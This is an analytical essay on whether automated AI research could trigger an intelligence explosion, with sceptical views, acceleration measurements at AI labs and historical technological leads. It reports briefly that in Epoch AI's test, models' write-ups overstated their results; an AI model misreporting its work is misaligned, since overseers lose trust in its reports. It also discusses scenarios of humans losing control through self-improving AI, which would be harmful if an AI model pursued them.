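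One reason to expect a slowdown is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law, but sustaining that pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Part of the slowdown comes from how much researchers have to know, which AI might handle better than people. But Thorstad thinks research slows mainly because the remaining problems are harder, which would slow machines too.

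Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that a sudden break is coming. If nine-tenths of a computation became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only ten times faster. Better hardware also depends on mines, factories and power stations, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest.

Physical limits also constrain growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if too much power runs through them. Engineers may find ways around some of these limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look.

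Finally, capability seems to grow more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

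This last objection depends on how one measures capability. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds of winning rise exponentially. It isn't obvious whether a measure like rating or one like odds better indicates how well an AI could design its successor.

### Whether improvement gets easier

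Bostrom's growth model, in which capability rises a thousandfold in under 18 months, makes the opposite assumption about difficulty. It calculates the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving an AI divided by recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the difficulty of adding each further unit of intelligence. The table assumes that the AI does the work itself, so effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*.

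| Difficulty of one more unit | Speed of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | Proportional to *I*² | Hyperbolic growth |
| Stays the same | Proportional to *I* | Exponential growth |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Constant | Linear growth |

Bostrom used the first row and justified it with Moore's law and advances in software. If constant effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, going from 100 units to 200 takes no more work than going from 1 to 2, so each unit takes a hundredth as much work. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold and that doubling the transistors doesn't double the intelligence. He argues that with both mistakes corrected, Bostrom's model doesn't even produce exponential growth.

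The second correction matters much more than the first. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If AI did all the research on chips, and twice as many transistors meant twice as much research, a doubling that took two years would be followed by one that took about 14 months and then one that took about 8. On these assumptions, the growing difficulty of finding ideas wouldn't be enough to prevent an explosion. A reader commenting on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, makes the more general point that the research output of AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty of improving them.

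If each doubling of transistors instead added a fixed amount to the research that AI could do, the extra 14% would eventually outweigh it and progress would slow. The real effect may be somewhere between the two. More chips can run more copies of an AI even if each copy is no smarter, but the copies would have to share computers for experiments and wait for new factories. These bottlenecks therefore seem a stronger objection than the scarcity of ideas, and measurements of today's AI research are better evidence on both than the history of chips.

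Another reader asked why the growth would have to last long, since people might lose control as soon as machines were smarter than they were. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. In a 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, with no accelerating growth and no machines far beyond human level. He regards this as a different claim that needs its own discussion. That is fair, but it limits what his paper can show, because an AI only somewhat better than the best engineers and generals, running in millions of copies, might still upset the balance of power.

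### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, since both changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the application of those methods in products, and adoption, when people and organisations start to use the products and reorganise around them. In their view, most benefits and harms come with use, so a laboratory breakthrough changes little by itself. The table gives examples from the essay and from a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology.

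| Stage | What slows it down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Limited computing power, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas | Researchers neglected neural networks for decades |
| Application | Costly mistakes, which rule out fast trial and error | AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took over twenty years |
| Adoption by individuals | Habits, and the time it takes to learn what a product is good for | Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, under 1% of users chose them on a given day |
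| Adoption by organisations | Changes to buildings, jobs, rules and laws | Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after the first power station |

Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more freedom. In medicine, caution slows adoption further, with good reason. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

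Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI couldn't remove such limits by improving its own design, because most of them lie outside the AI. A smarter AI might suggest a better drug, but someone would still have to test it on patients, and societies won't allow unlimited experiments on people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people using AI can remain a match for AI acting alone. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because people master tools, including AI, rather than because of their biology, so better AI can also make people better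 forecasters. If their predictions fail, AI adoption could still be slow, but it would be harder to believe that people will easily stay in control.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the prediction of slow adoption and the proposed limits on the speed of AI progress. The case for slow adoption is strongest in places such as hospitals and courts and weakest inside AI companies, where a software intelligence explosion would happen. These companies can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study, but Aschenbrenner's argument for a decisive lead is mainly about weapons.

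### What they say about faster progress

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they hardly discussed self-improving AI because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. They added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if someone achieved it. They have since given it more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

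Narayanan explains his reasons most clearly in a reply to a chart from Anthropic on how far AI had automated the company's work. He argues that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they release products only moderately faster. He expects the same in other jobs even if AI does every task that anyone can clearly specify, because people will still do the work that connects the tasks. He also warns that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, particularly if they all use similar models and arrive at similar ideas.

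Narayanan makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. He writes that such a loop could break human control and would be a better target for regulation than computing power. His argument therefore applies while people remain part of the process, but gives less reason to think that they always will.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects for AI self-improvement as well as the pace of adoption. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit transformation more than the pace of AI progress does.

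People can accept part of the case for a singularity and reject the rest. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon speed up its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reject the third. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much of the first but not the second. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but will not dramatically change the nature of the models.

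### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for misuse and accidents and to limit the damage, an approach they call resilience. They prefer this to nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argued that such restrictions would gain a few months at most, because publicly available models are only a few months behind the best. Nuclear controls can focus on enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are already widely known. To keep capable models out of reach for longer, governments would need ever more power over what companies and researchers may publish. A system that depends on one chokepoint can also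 fail all at once if someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one.

Resilience would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. Automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Although anyone could download these tools, they became a standard part of defence.

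Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker can use AI without having to reorganise a company. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether defences can keep up. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies and industries to work together, which the US government does badly. Some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

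### What would follow for power and policy

If these sceptics are right, AI will still shift power, but over decades and through markets, elections, courts and ordinary rivalry between states. A singleton would still be possible but harder to reach, because slower progress would give competitors time to catch up and governments time to react. In Davidson's example, one country outgrows another over about fifteen years, which requires AI and robots to do nearly all the work but not a sudden break.

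Thorstad argues in the podcast that anyone who expects AI to end the time of perils needs a singularity to explain where the AI would get its powers. Without a singularity, no single event would end the danger, and governments would have to keep managing pandemics, weapons and AI itself with institutions that improve slowly, if at all.

Some writers have proposed windfall clauses, which would bind AI companies to share profits above a certain level. Thorstad thinks these agreements would deserve enormous effort now if a singularity were coming, because a few companies could soon control most of the world economy. If it isn't coming, he thinks they are still important but less urgent. He also thinks people would then have less reason to pay to have their brains preserved in the hope that a future machine will run a copy of their minds, since the company storing them might fail long before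 anyone could do this.

Thorstad also thinks that anyone who fears an existential catastrophe from AI without a singularity has more to prove. They must show how a less powerful AI could defeat all its rivals and cause a catastrophe worse than even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably would. They must also explain why the work can't wait for later generations, who may be richer and better informed. Safety methods for the rule-based AI of the past might be useless for today's models, and today's methods could become obsolete too. He would rather donors spent more on poverty and disease, where they already know what works.

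The argument for waiting applies to distant dangers, but a gradual change can begin early, and some of it may be hard to undo by the time it is obvious.

### Losing power gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if AI improved only in small steps. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people lose bargaining power. Suppose taxes on wages fell from half of a government's revenue to a twentieth over thirty years, while taxes on AI companies made up the difference. The government would have less and less reason to side with voters against those companies, even without a coup or an AI rebellion. Kulveit and colleagues think this gradual loss of control could end in an existential catastrophe.

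Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still be needed. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. But they also write that if a person had to approve every decision, that person would usually approve them without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They hope audits and automatic monitoring will prevent both outcomes, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear competition will keep reducing the human role. Narayanan and Kapoor count concentration of power and mass surveillance among the most important risks of normal AI, though they doubt these would be existential.

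A critique of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Thorstad's objections would therefore rebut Kulveit and colleagues only if progress stopped before AI could replace most human work. If AI took fifty years to reach that point, people could still lose most of their influence, with no obvious moment at which to resist. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to collect data on how people's influence is changing, and governments to moderate the growth of AI's influence and strengthen people's.

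## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

The four views first disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up and keep doing so. In the most sudden version, called a software explosion, a company's models become far more capable within months using the chips it already owns.

AI already does much of the work at the leading AI companies, but Narayanan argues that research as a whole may still go only slightly faster. And if good ideas became harder to find, research could speed up without models improving any faster. So it matters whether a study measures which tasks AI can do, how fast research moves, or how quickly new models improve.

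### The threshold for acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the point where AI does all the research on AI software. In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates whenever each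 doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The threshold is *r* = 1, where *r* is the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of total research effort. A new ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Eth and Davidson think that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, and that handing all the research to AI might cut this to a month or two.

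| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 30 days | 27 days | 24 days | 21 days | 19 days |
| 3 | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days | 8 days | 5 days |

Even in the first row, software becomes about 30 times more capable in under a year. Eth and Davidson think better software, better chips and higher spending together now produce roughly the same gain in a year. So even below the threshold, AI that could already do all the research could still improve very fast for a year.

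Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, the median efficiency gain on large problems has been 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, though the comparison is crude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to today's leading models. They raise the figures because most leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, and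 their best guess is 1 to 4.

### The need for computing power

All these estimates come from decades when researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. Each new scale of hardware also made new algorithms worth trying, so researchers may have kept finding easy ideas that would have run out on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson accept the objection and lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold.

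They don't lower it further because more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could also catch bugs before an experiment started and stop the experiment as soon as the result was clear.

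Each model takes months to train, which is another limit, but companies could shorten that time. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its next model ten times larger and still finish in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay a software explosion rather than prevent it.

These replies show that limits on computing power needn't stop progress, but they don't show how much those limits would slow it. A large enough slowdown would bring *r* below 1.

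### Tasks that AI can do

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. Measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside AI companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published some in September 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research is done by AI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 types. Its model Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role on a six-level scale, from no involvement to working entirely alone.

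By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. The change may have been more gradual than the jump to 26% suggests, because a task counts only once it fully meets the definition of "led". If many tasks nearly met it in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to make them all count. The figures are also less reliable because Claude graded Claude's work.

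OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines whether agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, finish the tasks researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The results differ widely by type of work. In Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents are reported to have succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for inference, which means running a trained model.

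The tasks that researchers delegated also changed between March and October, which could account for part of the rise. If researchers first gave agents equal numbers of training-run checks and inference coding tasks, and later gave them four checks for every coding task, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI hasn't separated this effect from the effect of better models.

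In an earlier September report with the same main title, OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test of whether AI can find new methods by itself. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

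Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, took part in Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* summarises him as arguing that AI can automate research with a clear, measurable goal, but that a new paradigm comes from research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example is the decision to train a model to predict the next word of ordinary text while DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games. Epoch's test had a measurable goal, but it required something closer to a new idea than checking a training run does.

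Epoch's result is only weak evidence that AI is worse than an ordinary researcher, because it compares AI with a single method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given the same budget would probably have failed to match that method too.

### Whether research is going faster

If AI did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if staff spend the time they save checking what AI has done.

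Companies often try to measure the gain by surveying their employees. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one such survey, which Anthropic had included in a risk report published in February. METR concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

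The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent among 101 people surveyed in OpenAI's November study would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If the smaller team with agents did as much work as the full team without them, each remaining person would be about 1.7 times as productive. That would be a substantial gain, but the estimate has the same weakness as other staff estimates.

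When AI makes staff more productive, overall progress speeds up by less than their productivity does, because they still share a limited number of chips. Anthropic had estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly fortyfold, about ten times the increase so far, to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It thinks that doing the same work about five times as fast would be enough.

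If computing power is fixed and the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power *a*, Anthropic's estimate implies that *a* is about 0.19, and Redwood's implies about 0.43. A tenfold increase in labour would make progress 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's figure and 2.7 times as fast on Redwood's. This disagreement matters more than most of the uncertainty about how many tasks AI can do.

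Measures of activity are easier to collect. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. But an agent that spends a day on a bad idea adds as much to this total as one that spends a day on a good idea. OpenAI also reported in September that experiments per researcher had reached a record, though its computing power had also grown significantly. It expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, and computing power to become a more important limit as AI removed others.

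Some evidence suggests that agents now contribute ideas as well as labour. OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' judgement.

### Whether models are improving faster

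The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study was done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

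METR measured AI progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

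In Anthropic's own figures, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on when the faster trend began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* covers the period up to Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed with the next version, Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on one unusually good model.

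A similar acceleration happened before, when AI did far less of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer. A single good idea can therefore nearly double the pace of progress for a while, whether people or AI come up with it.

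The companies themselves find the question hard to judge. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, considered this more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

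Even if the figure of 1.9 were exact, it wouldn't show that *r* is above 1, because handing work to AI can speed up progress once without making it keep accelerating. To estimate *r*, METR would also need to know how fast total research effort had grown, including the work of agents. If that effort grew three times as fast as before while capability grew 1.9 times as fast, each doubling of effort now brings a smaller gain in capability than it used to. The extra computing power that companies bought in the same period makes the calculation harder.

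### What researchers expect

The evidence so far fits both Thorstad's objections to lasting acceleration and Narayanan's distinction between automating tasks and speeding up a whole process, but it also fits the opposite forecast. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, concludes from preliminary evidence that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its many authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

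*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in late 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The two groups may differ because of what each sees at work, or because of who chooses to work at these companies. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees aren't a fair sample of the field, since 182 researchers received invitations and some of the 25 were chosen because they had written about self-improvement.

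The researchers in Patel's debate agreed on much but gave different reasons why an explosion might not happen. According to 张, all three found it plausible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, thought AI could surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in three or four years. Patel asked what would most likely explain why no explosion had happened by 2036. Schulman suggested that each new model might impress people at first, then disappoint them because of its poor judgement. Beren Millidge of Zyphra thought AI might excel on every benchmark but still struggle in the real world. O'Neill thought further progress might need a fundamentally new technique that existing AI couldn't invent.

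### What another year of data could show

Some measurements would look different in an explosion than in steady fast progress:

| Measurement | Steady fast progress | Explosion driven by software |
|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double, with computing power for experiments held fixed | Stays the same or gets longer | Gets shorter with each doubling |
| Growth in capability compared with 2024 and 2025 | Settles at a multiple such as two | Keeps rising, for example from two to three to five |
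| Research that AI does entirely alone | Mostly routine work, while people choose the goals | Nearly all of it, including the choice of goals |
| Attempts to match new human methods, as in Epoch's test | AI achieves part of the gain | AI regularly finds better methods with the same computing power |

The first measurement is the most direct. The second gets more attention, but would probably take longer than a year to give a clear answer. Suppose models now gain as much in six months as they used to gain in a year. At a steady pace, there would be two such gains in the next twelve months. If each gain instead took 25% less time than the last, there would be about 2.4. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes both figures. After eighteen months, the totals would be 3 and about 4.8, a difference large enough to see clearly. By then, the accelerating series would be six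 months from infinite progress, unless a physical limit stopped it sooner.

A company could learn more, sooner, by experimenting on its own teams. It could give some randomly chosen teams more agents and others more computing power, then compare how much each team improved a model. The result would show how far AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, which is what Anthropic and Redwood disagree about. But the company might not share the result with outsiders, because it would help competitors. Anthropic told METR that it had removed information that could speed up other developers.

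## Do technological leads last?

Even if AI research speeds itself up, a leader can gain lasting control only if its rivals stay behind long enough for it to act. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and Britain led the world in industry for about a century. Both leads ended, for reasons that apply only partly to AI.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For most of the time in between, the American arsenal was tiny. The historian David Alan Rosenberg counted, from declassified records, nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None of them was ready to drop, since a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry them.

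In spring 1949, a committee of US officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. They did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and they thought its army could still advance quickly into Western Europe. To prevent a Soviet bomb permanently, the US would probably have had to invade and occupy the largest country in the world, though it had already cut its own forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million.

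Other prominent people besides Russell and von Neumann wanted to use the monopoly anyway. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. President Truman rejected preventive war.

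The monopoly ended sooner than American intelligence expected. The CIA had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The US found out about the test only because one of its aircraft collected radioactive dust near the Kamchatka peninsula a few days later. The Soviet device closely copied the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from the Los Alamos laboratory.

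While the US had a nuclear monopoly, it had too few bombs to win a war outright. It built enough, and gained its largest lead in numbers, only after the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. By 1953 the US had over a thousand warheads and the Soviet Union about 120, but by then a war could have brought nuclear attacks on American allies.

A lead in AI could be harder to close than the US lead in atomic bombs was, because an AI that does research helps to build its successor and a bomb doesn't. An AI company could also keep its best model secret, whereas the Soviet Union knew from August 1945 exactly what it had to match. In other ways a lead in AI is easier to close. The US never sold atomic bombs, but AI companies rent their models to millions of customers, and a rival can rent one and study it.

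### Britain's industrial lead

Davidson's suggestion that AI might raise the American share of world output from 25% to about 70% is based on the eightfold rise that Forethought gives for Britain in the industrial revolution. The size of that rise depends on the starting date. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that the United Kingdom produced about 1% of world output in 1500, 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. An eightfold rise therefore took more than three centuries, mostly before steam power, and the rise after 1700 was only about threefold. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose threefold, the US would reach about 50% of world output, the share at which Davidson thinks a country could start to outgrow everyone else.

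The rise looks much steeper in manufacturing alone. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880. By 1913 it had fallen to 14%, and the American share had reached 32%.

Parliament tried to keep the technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 his machines were spinning cotton in Rhode Island, 19 years after Richard Arkwright built his pioneering water-powered mill in Derbyshire.

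Other countries caught up with Britain only partly by copying. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry already produced 50% more per worker than British industry in 1870, and twice as much just before the First World War. *British Economic Growth and Development* finds that the US and Germany overtook Britain in output per person mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving their service industries. A follower with more land, people or capital can pass a leader once it has the basic technology.

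Britain also depended on selling to countries it might have wanted to outpace. *Britain Was Too Small*, a post on the Overcoming Bias blog, quotes an estimate that British incomes per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, and would have risen by only 5% without easy access to foreign markets. The post concludes that Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more on the rest of the world. Western Europe's lead lasted far longer than Britain's. In Bairoch's figures, India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 2% in 1900, when Britain ruled India and India could not protect its own industries. A lead in AI might likewise be short against China and very long against countries with few chips and little electricity.

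The analogy with Britain is weakest on speed. Britain's economy grew by about 2% a year at its best, so its output rose by only about half in the 20 years a rival might take to copy a machine. A country leading in AI might also be able to run a million copies of its best AI engineer, which Britain couldn't do with its human engineers. On the other hand, a thief can copy an AI model in hours, which is easier than memorizing how a spinning frame works.

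### How far behind the followers are

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify after downloading their weights, the numbers learned in training. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is also a rough guide to China's position.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By this method, the gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

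Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, and Epoch AI (2026) gives more detail on the average for 2026. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

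| Source | Ability | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | To October 2025 | About 3 |
| UK AISI | Cyber | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | General (DeepSeek V4) | April 2026 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| UK AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 |

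Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 was about two months behind instead of eight. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers, so the larger figures are probably closer to the truth.

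The reaction to Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shows how much this can matter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular text ranking at 40% lower cost, and that American officials had been counting on a lead of six to twelve months. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi trailed the best models on cyber tasks. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the strongest models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

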